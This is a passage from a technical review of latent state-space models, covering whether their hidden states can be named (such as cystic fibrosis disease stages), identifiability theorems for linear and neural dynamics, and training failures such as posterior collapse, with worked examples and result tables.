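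In *ProxAnn*, the best language models' answers were statistically indistinguishable from a human participant's, so replacing people with models could make such tests much cheaper. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) also asks a language model to judge which of two models' topics better describe a document. Researchers could run the *ProxAnn* test on a separated model by having people name a latent state from some of its observations and then judge whether the name fits new ones.

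### Reading states as stages of a disease

In medicine, a latent state could correspond to a category that doctors already use. Alaa and van der Schaar (2018) claimed in *Forecasting Individualized Disease Trajectories using Interpretable Deep Learning* that separating emission from transition "ensures" that hidden states stay clinically interpretable, because each state has its own distribution over test results and diagnoses. Their 2019 attentive state-space model also separates the two.

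Alaa and van der Schaar trained the 2019 model on the records of 10,263 people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. The UK registry supplied 90 variables per patient, mostly from annual visits. Each of the model's three latent states has a mean and spread for every continuous measurement and a set of risks for related illnesses, so a clinician can read the states almost like a table of patient groups.

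The most important measurement is FEV1, the amount of air a person can breathe out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person. Its mean was 79% in state 1, 68% in state 2 and 53% in state 3. The risks of diabetes and several other conditions were also higher in states 2 and 3 than in state 1. Alaa and van der Schaar therefore interpret the states as stages of the disease.

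They add that the model's three mean FEV1 values match the cutoffs in guidelines for referring patients for a lung transplant, and so can guide decisions. But all three means are higher than the cutoffs in the US and international guidelines cited here. *Lung transplant referral practice patterns* (Bartley, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 1998 US guidelines encouraged referral when FEV1 was below 30%. The 2019 revision recommends referral below 50% if lung function is falling rapidly, below 40% with other signs of shortened survival, and below 30% for everyone. The international criteria in *Timing of lung transplant evaluation* are also 30%, or 40% with other signs.

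The word "stage" also implies a direction, which clinicians can check against the transition probabilities. The model's baseline table is:

| Current state | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

A patient in the most severe state is more than twice as likely to return to the mildest state as to the middle one. If these probabilities applied indefinitely, about 54% of patients would eventually be in state 1 at any given time. Both results are hard to reconcile with stages of a progressive disease, although treatment can improve lung function and measurements vary from year to year. The 2018 model avoided this problem by allowing patients to move only to the next stage, so its design guaranteed the order of the stages.

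A NeurIPS reviewer of Alaa and van der Schaar's 2019 paper wrote that clinically meaningful states could be hoped for but were "by no means a guarantee". Another asked whether the pattern of diabetes risk would hold with a different random seed. Clinicians could assign stages to a sample of records without seeing the model's assignments, then compare the two sets. This would test the state names on individual patients, whereas the emission means describe only the average patient in each state.

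*Genetics-Driven Personalized Disease Progression Model* (2025) uses the attentive model as a baseline alongside the deep Markov model.

### What a simple emission costs

A simple emission model makes states easier to name, but the rest of the model then has to account for the complexity of the data. Suppose a house's electricity use follows the same curve every day, with morning and evening peaks. A model with a neural decoder needs only one latent variable, the hour. The transition adds one each hour and resets at midnight, and the decoder maps the hour to electricity use. Because the decoder has only one input, a person can plot it as a curve.

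A linear emission can't turn the hour into a curve with two peaks. One solution is to add latent coordinates. A wave that repeats every 24 hours and another that repeats every 12 can approximate the curve, and each wave needs two coordinates to represent its position in the cycle. The transition is still simple, but the hour is now spread over four coordinates. The other solution is to make the latent state the electricity use itself. The emission is then trivial, but a reading of 0.8 kW could occur on the way up to a peak or on the way down, so the transition must also depend on earlier readings.

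Wu and colleagues' model uses both solutions. Its electricity version has 30 latent coordinates, a two-layer GRU with 80 units per layer, and 296,808 parameters in total. The attentive model has only three states, but an LSTM computes its attention weights from the patient's past observations. Like Wu and colleagues' model, it therefore passes the emission test but fails the memory and feedback tests.

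The extra complexity in the transition seems to improve predictions. Alaa and van der Schaar compared their model with a hidden Markov model and with an LSTM trained directly on the prediction task. The scores below are for predicting conditions one year ahead. Each is the probability that a model ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Condition | Hidden Markov model | LSTM | Attentive model |
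|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| Allergic reaction to a lung fungus | 0.686 | 0.740 | 0.787 |
| Depression | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.751 |
| Pancreatitis | 0.625 | 0.578 | 0.696 |
| *Pseudomonas* lung infection | 0.610 | 0.671 | 0.680 |

The attentive model scored higher than the hidden Markov model on every condition, and their reported intervals overlap only for depression and pancreatitis. Its lead over the LSTM is less certain, because the intervals for those two models overlap for every condition except pancreatitis. Still, there is no sign here that having three nameable states made predictions worse, unlike in the State Space LSTM's results on Wikipedia.

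Alaa and van der Schaar argue that a Markov model is easy to interpret only because it doesn't explain much. But a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that a hidden Markov model can also have memory if each state includes the stages of the last few years. With three stages and three years, the model would have 27 combined states and 81 possible transitions, which a clinician could still read in a table. The comparison didn't include such a model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required an LSTM.

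## Whether the data determine the latent state

Word lists and loading matrices describe the latent states of one trained model. Another model might fit the same data equally well with different latent states, and a person reading its emissions would name those states differently. Premise 3 of the six-premise argument rules this out, apart from harmless relabelling.

The strictest form of the requirement is that no two parameter settings give the same distribution of observations. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call this very hard to achieve in deep latent-variable models. They define a weaker form, in which settings that give the same distribution must agree up to a stated class of transformations. For a continuous latent state z, the main grades of identifiability are:

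- Up to an invertible map: the learned state is z' = ψ(z), where ψ is any smooth function with a smooth inverse. Distances and directions in the latent space can change completely.
- Up to an affine map: the learned state is z' = Mz + b, where M is an invertible matrix. Straight lines stay straight, but each learned coordinate can mix all the true ones.
- Up to permutation and scaling: each learned coordinate is one true coordinate in different units, and the order is unknown. Some results also allow a shift of the zero point.

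Single coordinates can be named safely only if the data determine the latent state up to permutation and scaling. Moran and Aragam use a slightly weaker criterion, which requires each learned coordinate to be an invertible function of one true factor but allows its scale to be stretched unevenly. The difficulty mainly concerns continuous states, because an invertible map between K discrete labels can only reorder them.

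### Two descriptions of one river

Take a linear dynamical system whose transition noise w_t has covariance Q:

z_t = A z_{t-1} + w_t,  x_t = C z_t + v_t

Choose any invertible matrix M and let z'_t = M z_t. Multiplying the first equation by M and replacing z with M⁻¹z' gives

z'_t = M A M⁻¹ z'_{t-1} + M w_t,  x_t = C M⁻¹ z'_t + v_t

This is another linear dynamical system, with

A' = M A M⁻¹,  C' = C M⁻¹,  Q' = M Q Mᵀ

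The observation noise v_t stays the same, and M also transforms the distribution of the first state. Every x_t is identical in both systems, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

Suppose a gauge measures a river just below the point where two tributaries join. Let z_1 and z_2 be the tributaries' flows above their usual levels. Apart from noise, z_1 falls each day to 0.9 of its previous value and z_2 falls to 0.5. The transition matrix A has the rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the emission matrix C is the single row (1, 1). If the change of coordinates M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then A' has the rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5), and C' is (1, 0).

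| | Original model | Transformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Next value of coordinate 1 | 0.9 z_1 | 0.9 z'_1 − 0.4 z'_2 |
| Next value of coordinate 2 | 0.5 z_2 | 0.5 z'_2 |
| Gauge reading | z_1 + z_2 | z'_1 |

With excess flows of 10 and 4, the gauge reads 14 today, and the original model predicts 9 + 2 = 11 tomorrow. The transformed model also predicts 11, from 0.9 × 14 − 0.4 × 4. But the original model has two independent components that both contribute to the reading, while the transformed model has one observed component and a hidden one that lowers the observed one's next value.

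Releasing extra water into the fast tributary would raise both today's flow and tomorrow's. The transformed coordinate z'_2 equals the fast tributary's flow, but raising it while holding z'_1 fixed also means taking the same amount of water out of the slow tributary, which leaves today's flow unchanged and lowers tomorrow's. An analyst with only the transformed model might mistake this for the effect of adding water to the fast tributary alone.

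Requiring independent noise in each coordinate would rule out this M. If the two tributaries have independent noise of variance 1, Q' has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the transformed noise is correlated. But rotating the original axes by 45 degrees keeps the noise independent. A then has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), and C becomes (0, 1.41). In this third model, each component affects the other, and the gauge measures only one of them.

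All three models agree on the eigenvalues of A, 0.9 and 0.5, which are the rates at which disturbances die away. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues, 2025) defines a linear system as stable if all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, so the models also agree on stability. The data also determine the number of dimensions if the model has no redundant coordinates. For example, if both tributaries decayed at 0.9, their total would too, and we could not tell from the gauge that there were two. The data don't determine the choice of axes or which variable drives which.

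*An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* (2023) states the converse, that linear systems which respond identically to their inputs differ only by such a change of coordinates. Bryutkin and colleagues deal with the ambiguity using canonical forms, which allow just one set of matrices for each input-output behaviour. This makes estimation much easier, but the choice of form is a convention. Requiring A to be diagonal would recover the two tributaries here only because they don't affect each other. If one fed the other, a diagonal A would hide the connection.

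The Gaussian version of the State Space LSTM has the same freedom when its covariance is unrestricted. The LSTM's input weights can undo M, its output function can apply M, and the emission matrix can compensate for the change. The forecasting model of Rangapuram and colleagues avoids the problem because its equations have a fixed form.

### Neural transitions and emissions

Neural networks can absorb curved changes of coordinates as well as linear ones. If the true emission is f and the true transition is F, then for any smooth invertible ψ the functions

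f'(z') = f(ψ⁻¹(z')),  F'(z') = ψ(F(ψ⁻¹(z')))

describe the same observations in the coordinates z' = ψ(z). A sufficiently flexible pair of networks can represent f' and F' as easily as f and F, provided the noise can change shape to match.

The classic proof of non-uniqueness comes from independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from their mixtures, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. The solution is unique up to order and scale if the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing is nonlinear and unrestricted.

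Darmois gave one construction in 1952. If height and weight are the two observed quantities, each person's weight can be replaced with their weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile has the same distribution at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together still determine weight. Judged by independence alone, height is therefore one of the original sources. But swapping height and weight makes weight a source instead, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls an "absurd case". *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) adds that the construction works equally well after any initial transformation of the data, so there are infinitely many possible answers. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) gives the version for any number of variables, which adds one conditional percentile at a time.

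*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second family of false solutions, which move the sources without changing their overall distribution. For example, a round Gaussian distribution stays the same if each point is rotated about the centre by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre. The emission model can undo this rotation, so the data stay the same too.

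These constructions treat every observation as a separate draw. In a sequence, the transitions must match as well, and the twist would generally make Gaussian transition noise non-Gaussian. The dynamics can therefore help determine the latent state, but only if the model restricts them, because a transition network that can produce any distribution can also represent the twisted transitions.

### What survives a curved change of coordinates

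Some properties of the dynamics are the same in every smooth coordinate system. Without noise, if z* is a fixed point, so that F(z*) = z*, then F' maps ψ(z*) to ψ(F(z*)) = ψ(z*), which is therefore a fixed point of the transformed rule. Near a fixed point, the rule is approximately linear, with a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. If J is the Jacobian of F at z* and M is the Jacobian of ψ there, the new Jacobian is M J M⁻¹. This is the same formula as in the river example, so the eigenvalues and the stability of the fixed point stay the same. At other points, the Jacobian of ψ can differ between the start and end of a step, so the eigenvalues can change.

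*Neural Vector Field Transformations* (2026) gives the corresponding result for continuous time. It notes that a continuous but non-smooth change of coordinates preserves a fixed point's stability but not necessarily its eigenvalues. *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings* (2021) explains that in discrete time, periodic orbits also correspond one to one and keep their stability. A researcher can therefore report that a system has two stable resting states without knowing what any latent coordinate means.

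The data must still cover the relevant region of state space. In simulations with known dynamics, *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) matched learned fixed points to true ones and compared their eigenvalues. Some matched better than others, apparently because the training trajectories did not fully constrain the dynamics near some fixed points.

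### Labels that change the latent distribution

Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a latent-variable model with a single fixed prior p(z) is never identifiable. With a round Gaussian prior, for instance, rotating the latent space leaves the prior unchanged, and the emission model can reverse the rotation. Their solution, the identifiable variational autoencoder, replaces the fixed prior with p(z | u), where u is an observed variable such as a class label or the segment of a recording. Suppose the first coordinate varies much more than the second in one segment and much less in another. A 45-degree rotation would make the coordinates correlated within each segment, which the model doesn't allow.

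The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Different latent states must give different noise-free observations.
- The latent coordinates must be independent given u, with distributions from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian.
- u must take enough values that change these distributions in sufficiently different ways. Five Gaussian coordinates with changing means and variances need at least eleven.

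The proof compares two models that fit the data equally well. To express the density of the observations in terms of z, each model needs a correction for how its emission function stretches space. This correction doesn't depend on u, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for one value of u from the equation for another:

log p(z | u_1) − log p(z | u_0) = log p'(z' | u_1) − log p'(z' | u_0)

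For Gaussians, each side is a weighted sum of the coordinates and their squares, plus a constant. With enough values of u, solving these equations shows that the coordinates and squares in one model are linear functions of those in the other. If the variances change as well as the means, then under further smoothness conditions the two models can differ only in the order of the coordinates and a separate transformation of each one. If only the means change, the coordinates in one model may still be mixtures of those in the other.

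Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on five latent variables, mixed by a neural network into five observations, over 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. When they paired each coordinate their model learned with a true variable, the average correlation was above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants failed to recover the variables.

A score of this size doesn't guarantee that the dynamics have the right interpretation. In the river example with equal independent noise, the total flow has a correlation of 0.89 with the slow tributary, and the other transformed coordinate matches the fast tributary exactly. The average correlation is 0.95, even though the transformed model includes a flow-suppressing hidden variable that doesn't exist in the river.

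The published paper also claimed that the result covered discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations suggest that recovery is still possible, but the theorem doesn't apply to discrete data such as words or clicks.

Other proofs use temporal structure. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods, starting with work from 2016 that relied on changes between segments of a recording. The early methods assumed that latent variables don't influence one another. A 2022 method allowed such influence, provided that the distribution of the next state changes enough with the past. Tolle and colleagues note that temporal structure alone can't rule out rotations when interacting variables have Gaussian noise of constant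 size, which is the standard assumption.

### Regimes with different noise

Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, get the missing variation from regimes that the model has to infer. Each regime k has its own dynamics:

z_t ~ N(m_k(z_{t-1}), Σ_k),  x_t = f(z_t, ε_t)

Here m_k is a nonlinear function, Σ_k is a diagonal covariance matrix and ε_t is extra noise. The next regime depends on the current one and on the latent state, as when a ball changes direction on reaching a wall. "Recurrent" in the title refers to this feedback, not to a recurrent neural network. The emission function f is a normalizing flow, a neural network made of invertible layers. Its inverse recovers z_t and ε_t exactly, so training can maximise the likelihood itself rather than the ELBO.

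The first of the proof's three stages separates the regimes. Given the past, the distribution of the next observation is a mixture with one component per regime, weighted by how likely the past makes that regime. For example, a ball in the middle of a box may be moving in any of four diagonal directions. Its position alone doesn't reveal the direction, but the preceding frames do. Four histories that end at the same position give four different mixtures of the same four components, which is enough to solve for the components. This requires regimes that tend to persist and that leave clearly different traces. With further conditions on the regimes' noise and average movements, the data determine everything about the components except their order.

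In the second stage, each component is a single Gaussian transition observed through the emission function. The latent states then agree up to an affine map, by an argument like that of Khemakhem and colleagues. The argument requires at least one regime in which small changes to the latent state, in any direction, lead to distinct changes in the expected next state.

The third stage removes the remaining mixture by comparing noise across regimes. If M mixes the coordinates, the covariances become M Σ_1 Mᵀ and M Σ_2 Mᵀ. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives

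M (Σ_1 Σ_2⁻¹) M⁻¹

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of M. Suppose the two coordinates have noise variances of 1 and 4 in regime 1, and 4 and 1 in regime 2. The eigenvalues are then 0.25 and 4, and because they differ, the columns are determined up to order and scale. If regime 2 were twice as noisy in every direction, the eigenvalues would be equal and any rotation would still be possible.

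Balsells-Rodas and colleagues tested their model, ΩSDS, on 10,000 videos of such a ball. The first two columns of results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 when the model recovers the regimes perfectly. The last column measures how different two images look, so lower is better.

| Model | Regimes in observed frames | Regimes in predicted frames | Image error after 500 frames |
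|---|---|---|---|
| iSDS, an earlier identifiable model | 0.819 | 0.345 | 0.106 |
| ΩSDS without feedback | 0.867 | 0.362 | 0.092 |
| SNLDS, with feedback but not designed for identifiability | 0.998 | 0.913 | 0.059 |
| ΩSDS with feedback | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.027 |
| VRNN, without regimes | – | – | 0.028 |

The feedback from position to regime made the biggest difference. SNLDS recovered the regimes almost as well as the full model, so recovery here doesn't seem to depend on the identifiability theorem. The VRNN comparison does show that a model with an identifiable state can predict just as well as one without.

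### Environments with different parameters

Some systems follow one rule with parameters that vary from case to case, such as pendulums with different amounts of damping. In *Meta-iLaD*, Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026) write the transition as z_t = F(z_{t-1}; c), where c is constant within a sequence and has a similar role to the constant vector that Shah and colleagues added to LFADS. Earlier identifiable models gave each environment a label, which doesn't help with an environment absent from the training data. Meta-iLaD instead estimates c from a few other sequences recorded in the same environment. This is a form of meta-learning, because the model is trained to adapt to many environments.

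If c has d coordinates and the data include at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different environments, the theorem determines c up to permutation, scaling and shift. The subtraction argument of Khemakhem and colleagues shows that the coordinates of c and their squares are linear functions of the learned coordinates and their squares. Now suppose a true coordinate were a mixture of two learned ones, c_1 = ĉ_1 + ĉ_2. Then

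c_1² = ĉ_1² + 2 ĉ_1 ĉ_2 + ĉ_2²

The term ĉ_1 ĉ_2 is neither a coordinate nor a square, so this mixture is impossible. If c_1 depended on ĉ_1², its square would contain a fourth power, which is also impossible. Each true coordinate must therefore be a scaled and shifted copy of one learned coordinate.

A separate theorem shows that data from at least 2m + 1 environments determine a latent state z_t with m coordinates, up to the order of the coordinates and an invertible transformation of each one. The data also determine the transition function, up to the corresponding changes. The theorem assumes that the coordinates of z_t are independent given the previous state and the context sequences. This is a strong assumption, since uncertainty about a pendulum's damping, for example, could make several coordinates vary together.

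Ye and colleagues trained several models on videos of simulated pendulums. The table gives the average correlations with the true latent state and environment during reconstruction, and the mean squared errors of the images.

| Model | Latent state | Environment | Reconstruction error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-iLaD | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| IDF, identifiable with labels | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.378 | 12.6 |
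| TDRL, identifiable with labels | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.398 | – |
| MoNODE, no guarantee | 0.23 | 0.24 | 3.67 | 4.62 |

IDF reconstructed the images almost as well as Meta-iLaD, but its prediction error was 35 times as large. When a model sees the whole sequence, it can infer each latent state without having learned the environment, and the gap becomes visible only when it has to predict. (Ye and colleagues had to write their own version of IDF because no public one existed.)

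The theorem doesn't account for all of the recovery. When Ye and colleagues inferred c from the same sequence the model was predicting, which the theorem doesn't cover, the correlation with the true environment was still 0.91, compared with 0.97 with numbered labels. The main advantage of context sequences is that they also work in new environments. On recordings of five people walking, Meta-iLaD's prediction error was 19.5, compared with 32.1 for IDF. For a person left out of training, it rose to 78.7, compared with 118 for IDF.

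### Interventions

An experimenter who can act on the latent state doesn't have to wait for it to vary. Tolle and colleagues model the effect of electrical stimulation on a brain circuit:

z_{t+1} = m_t ⊙ F(z_t) + B u_t + noise

The input u_t is the stimulation, and B determines which latent coordinates it reaches. The mask m_t multiplies each coordinate by 0 if the stimulation reaches it and by 1 otherwise. A stimulated coordinate therefore no longer depends on the past and takes the value the stimulation sets, plus noise. Tolle and colleagues call this a hard intervention.

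They first prove identifiability up to an affine map without using interventions. The emission function must be smooth and invertible on its range, and the transition noise must be Gaussian with constant covariance. With one latent dimension, the argument is short. Suppose two models give the same observations and ψ maps the first model's latent state to the second's. Take the logarithm of each transition density and differentiate it with respect to both z_t and z_{t-1}. The correction for how ψ stretches space drops out because it involves only z_t, which leaves

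F_1'(z_{t-1}) / Q_1 = ψ'(z_t) × F_2'(ψ(z_{t-1})) ψ'(z_{t-1}) / Q_2

where primes denote slopes and Q_1 and Q_2 are the noise variances. The left side doesn't depend on z_t, so ψ'(z_t) can't either, as long as F_1 has a nonzero slope somewhere. ψ is therefore a straight line. Intuitively, a curved map would stretch the noise in some places and squeeze it in others.

The theorem requires z_t to depend only on z_{t-1}, so it doesn't cover the State Space LSTM, whose LSTM remembers earlier states. It doesn't cover the deep Kalman filter either, because that model lets the size of the noise vary with the state. The theorem therefore can't rule out nonlinear ambiguity in these models' states, though that doesn't mean the ambiguity exists.

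Interventions then narrow down the affine map. Let D be a diagonal matrix with the true model's mask on its diagonal, and D' the same for the learned model. Comparing their predictions with and without stimulation gives

M D = D' M

If a stimulation reaches a true coordinate but not a learned one, or the reverse, the entry of M that connects them must be zero. In the river example, a dam could set the slow tributary's flow regardless of its flow the day before. The total flow would then no longer depend on the slow tributary's past flow, but it would still depend on the fast one's. The transformed model can't reproduce this, because its first coordinate must either keep all of its dependence on the past or lose all of it.

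Identifying the latent state up to permutation, scaling and shift requires that, for every pair of latent coordinates, at least one intervention affects exactly one of them. This can take fewer interventions than there are coordinates. For example, four well-chosen stimulation patterns can distinguish twelve coordinates, because four patterns can affect or miss a coordinate in sixteen different ways.

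Tolle and colleagues tested the effect of interventions on a simulated model of decision-making with two stable states. As the number of interventions in the training data increased from none to about 600, the accuracy of the latent states rose from near chance to near its maximum. Varying the strength of stimulation helped more than varying its timing. The latent accuracy score requires the states to match coordinate by coordinate, so a model trained without interventions could score badly even if it had found the right latent space up to an affine map. Reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when the latent states were wrong, but accuracy at predicting whole trajectories from the starting state closely followed latent accuracy.

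### When the assumptions fail

All these proofs depend on conditions that real data may not meet:

| Result | Condition | How real data might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Latent coordinates are independent given the label | Several causes change together within a segment |
| Balsells-Rodas and colleagues | The emission is invertible | One object hides another in a video |
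| Ye and colleagues | There are enough sufficiently different environments | Few patients have comparable clinical conditions |
| Tolle and colleagues | Stimulation cuts a coordinate off from its past | The current only nudges ongoing activity |

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues concede that researchers can't verify the assumptions when the latent space is unknown, which limits how far they can interpret what a model has learned. The dancer videos they use have no ground-truth regimes to compare with, so they base labels such as "move up" and "move down" on how the segments look. The theorems also assume that two models match the data distribution exactly, while real models fit a limited sample approximately.

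Recovery may tolerate some violations of the assumptions, since it was partly robust when Tolle and colleagues softened the interventions in simulations. They also used recordings from one person with epilepsy to test how well the model predicted responses to stimulation at a site left out of training. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.37 for a version with linear dynamics. The difference supports nonlinear dynamics, but both versions learned from interventions, so the comparison doesn't test whether the latent coordinates are unique. The test site was also only 3.5 mm from one used in training.

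Researchers can answer the objection more directly by training the same model from several random seeds to test approximate recovery. If the theory guarantees uniqueness up to an affine map, they can fit the best affine map between the latent states of two runs and measure what remains unexplained on new data. If it guarantees uniqueness up to permutation and scaling, they should allow only those transformations. Two runs that found the first two descriptions of the river would pass the affine test perfectly but fail the stricter one. A researcher could then report the decay rates of 0.9 and 0.5 but not the suppressing variable.

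Comparing two systems is harder when even an affine map is too strict. *DFORM* (2024) describes a method that learns a smooth change of coordinates between two systems and measures how well their dynamics then agree. One test paired each system with a linearly transformed copy of itself, so a perfect match existed. The similarity exceeded 0.99 for 22 of 30 oscillators and 26 of 30 systems with branching fixed points. A poor match between two runs may therefore mean only that the method failed to align them.

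If runs fit equally well but their states clearly disagree, the guarantee has failed in practice, because of the assumptions, the limited data or the training. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the guarantee holds, because the runs can share a bias. For example, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues initialise the dynamics from the principal components of the data and keep the latent states close to them early in training. Separate runs could agree on the axes because they started from the same axes, so a convincing test would vary the initialisation method as well as the seed.

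## Whether training puts the dynamics into the latent state

Even if the data determine the latent state, training may produce a model with a different one, because training optimizes the model to fit the observations, and a model can do this without having the right dynamics. Premise 4 of the six-premise argument is that this does not happen. *Efficient Learning of Deep State Space Models via Importance Smoothing* makes a related distinction between modelling to estimate a system's properties from measurements and modelling to generate artificial measurements.

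### Distortion and rate

Klushyn and colleagues call the ELBO's reconstruction loss the distortion and its divergence term the rate:

ELBO = −(distortion + rate)

After the first step, the rate measures how far the inferred states depart from the transition model's predictions. Suppose two models of the same video clip have these costs:

| Model | Distortion | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
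| B | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Models A and B both have an ELBO of −100, but A's latent states carry more information about the clip and reproduce it more accurately, while B's stay closer to what its transition model predicts. If the clip shows a swinging pendulum, B's states might record the pendulum's rough angle but not its speed.

A low rate can also be a good sign. If the pendulum's motion has no noise, an ideal model would encode the angle and velocity at the first step and add almost no information from the images afterwards, because its transition model would predict the rest. But the rate is also low if the inference network ignores the images.

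### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse, where the posterior equals the prior, is the extreme case. Training can reach it as follows:

1. At the start, the emission model hasn't learned to use z_t, so information in z_t does little to reduce the distortion.
2. That information still adds to the rate. The quickest way to reduce the total cost is to move the posterior towards the prior.
3. With little information left in z_t, the emission model learns to predict observations without it, for example by producing an average image.
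4. Once the emission model ignores z_t, a more informative posterior can't reduce the distortion. Only the rate still affects the inference network, and it keeps the posterior at the prior.

A powerful emission model makes collapse more likely because it can predict well without z_t. It might generate an image one pixel at a time, using the pixels it has already produced. A recurrent side path has a similar effect. Suppose encoding the pendulum's angle costs 20 in rate, and the side path feeds only the emission model:

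| Model | Cost if z_t is ignored | Cost if z_t encodes the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Without a side path | 100 | 70 + 20 = 90 |
| With a side path | 85 | 68 + 20 = 88 |

Collapse is a training failure in a model without the side path, because a better solution exists. Adding the side path gives the collapsed model the better ELBO, so even a perfect optimiser would reach it.

A common remedy, annealing, multiplies the rate by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. This gives the emission model time to learn to use z_t before the penalty reaches full strength. Another exempts a small amount of rate from the penalty, so that reducing the rate below that amount doesn't lower the penalty further. Designers can also weaken the emission model or remove the side path. These methods encourage z_t to carry some information, but they don't determine which information. For example, z_t in a model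 of a pendulum could encode the angle but not the velocity.

### Training with a limit on distortion

Klushyn and colleagues found this kind of partial failure in several models. They presented *Latent Matters* at NeurIPS in 2021, although the preprint appeared only in February 2026. They identify three causes:

- Different combinations of rate and distortion can give the same ELBO, so a high value doesn't imply correct dynamics.
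- Most models assume that the first latent state has a simple Gaussian distribution. Training clips can start at almost any point in a system's motion, so the real distribution may be much more complicated. The Gaussian can distort the posterior, or the transition model may never learn to handle the starting states that the Gaussian produces.
- Recurrent networks often approximate filtering and smoothing poorly. In the transition model, they can also hold information that belongs in z_t.

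To address the first cause, Klushyn and colleagues minimise the rate while keeping the distortion D below a limit D_0. The training objective is

L = R + λ(D − D_0)

where R is the rate. The weight λ rises while the distortion is above the limit and moves back towards 1 once it is below. At λ = 1, minimising L is the same as maximising the ELBO, since D_0 is a constant. The method therefore ends with the usual objective but takes a different route to it. At first, only the emission model and inference network train. The transition model joins when the distortion reaches the limit. In one run on pendulum videos, the latent state represented the angle first and the velocity only after this point.

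For the second cause, they replace the Gaussian with a learned distribution over starting states. For the third, they introduce the extended Kalman variational autoencoder (EKVAE), which has no recurrent network. An encoder compresses each image into a short vector a_t, and the rest of the model is close to a linear dynamical system:

z_{t+1} = F(z_t, u_t) z_t + B(z_t, u_t) u_t + noise,  a_t = H z_t + noise

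Here u_t is an action, such as a push on the pendulum. F and B are blends of a small set of learned matrices, and a neural network computes the proportions from the current state and action. A version of the Kalman filter can then compute the beliefs. Designers can also fix H so that it selects only the first few coordinates of z_t. For the pendulum, two coordinates represent the angle and the third represents the angular velocity, which a single image can't show.

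Klushyn and colleagues tested the models on 500 pendulum videos of 15 frames each. In the table, R² measures how well a linear regression on the latent state predicts the true angle or velocity, where 1 is perfect. The deep Kalman smoother is the smoothing version of Krishnan and colleagues' deep Kalman filter.

| Model | Training | ELBO | Angle R² | Velocity R² | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
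| Deep Kalman smoother | Annealing | 804.0 | 0.330 | 0.040 | 0.0212 |
| Deep Kalman smoother | Distortion limit | 804.1 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.00236 |
| Deep Kalman smoother | Limit and learned starting distribution | 804.7 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.00173 |
| EKVAE | Annealing | 804.2 | 0.687 | 0.339 | 0.00194 |
| EKVAE | Limit and learned starting distribution | 807.3 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.000199 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence against premise 4. The deep Kalman smoother fully separates transition from emission, yet after training with annealing, its latent state had almost no linear relationship to the velocity. The distortion limit raised the velocity R² from 0.040 to 0.962 while changing the ELBO by only 0.1.

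R² is also an imperfect measure of whether the latent state captures the dynamics. The annealed EKVAE predicted slightly better than the deep Kalman smoother with the distortion limit, despite much lower R² values. The EKVAE may have encoded some of the state in a curved form that a linear regression can't detect.

The pattern was similar for a simulated robot arm with two joints, filmed in colour at 64 × 64 pixels. The annealed EKVAE had R² values of 0.052 for the second joint's angle and 0.091 for its velocity. With the limit and the learned starting distribution, these values rose to 0.986 and 0.987, and prediction error fell from 0.00182 to 0.000164.

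### The velocity in the side path

Better training doesn't solve the problem if the transition model includes a recurrent network. Klushyn and colleagues applied the same improvements to the recurrent state-space model and to the Kalman variational autoencoder, in which an LSTM sets the coefficients of a linear transition. The latent states predicted the pendulum's angle well (R² of 0.915 and 0.989) but its velocity poorly (0.086 and 0.043).

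To find out where the model encoded velocity, the researchers started predictions from steps 1 and 5. At step 1, smoothing gave z_1 information from all five images, but the recurrent state had information from only the first. At step 5, both had information from all five. If z_t held the velocity, predictions from both steps should be good.

| Model | Error starting from step 1 | Error starting from step 5 |
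|---|---|---|
| Kalman variational autoencoder | 0.00287 | 0.000424 |
| Recurrent state-space model | 0.00310 | 0.000480 |

Predictions from step 1 had the correct initial position but the wrong motion, and their errors were more than six times as large. The velocity was therefore in the recurrent state, and premise 1 fails for both models.

### Activity that the true system lacks

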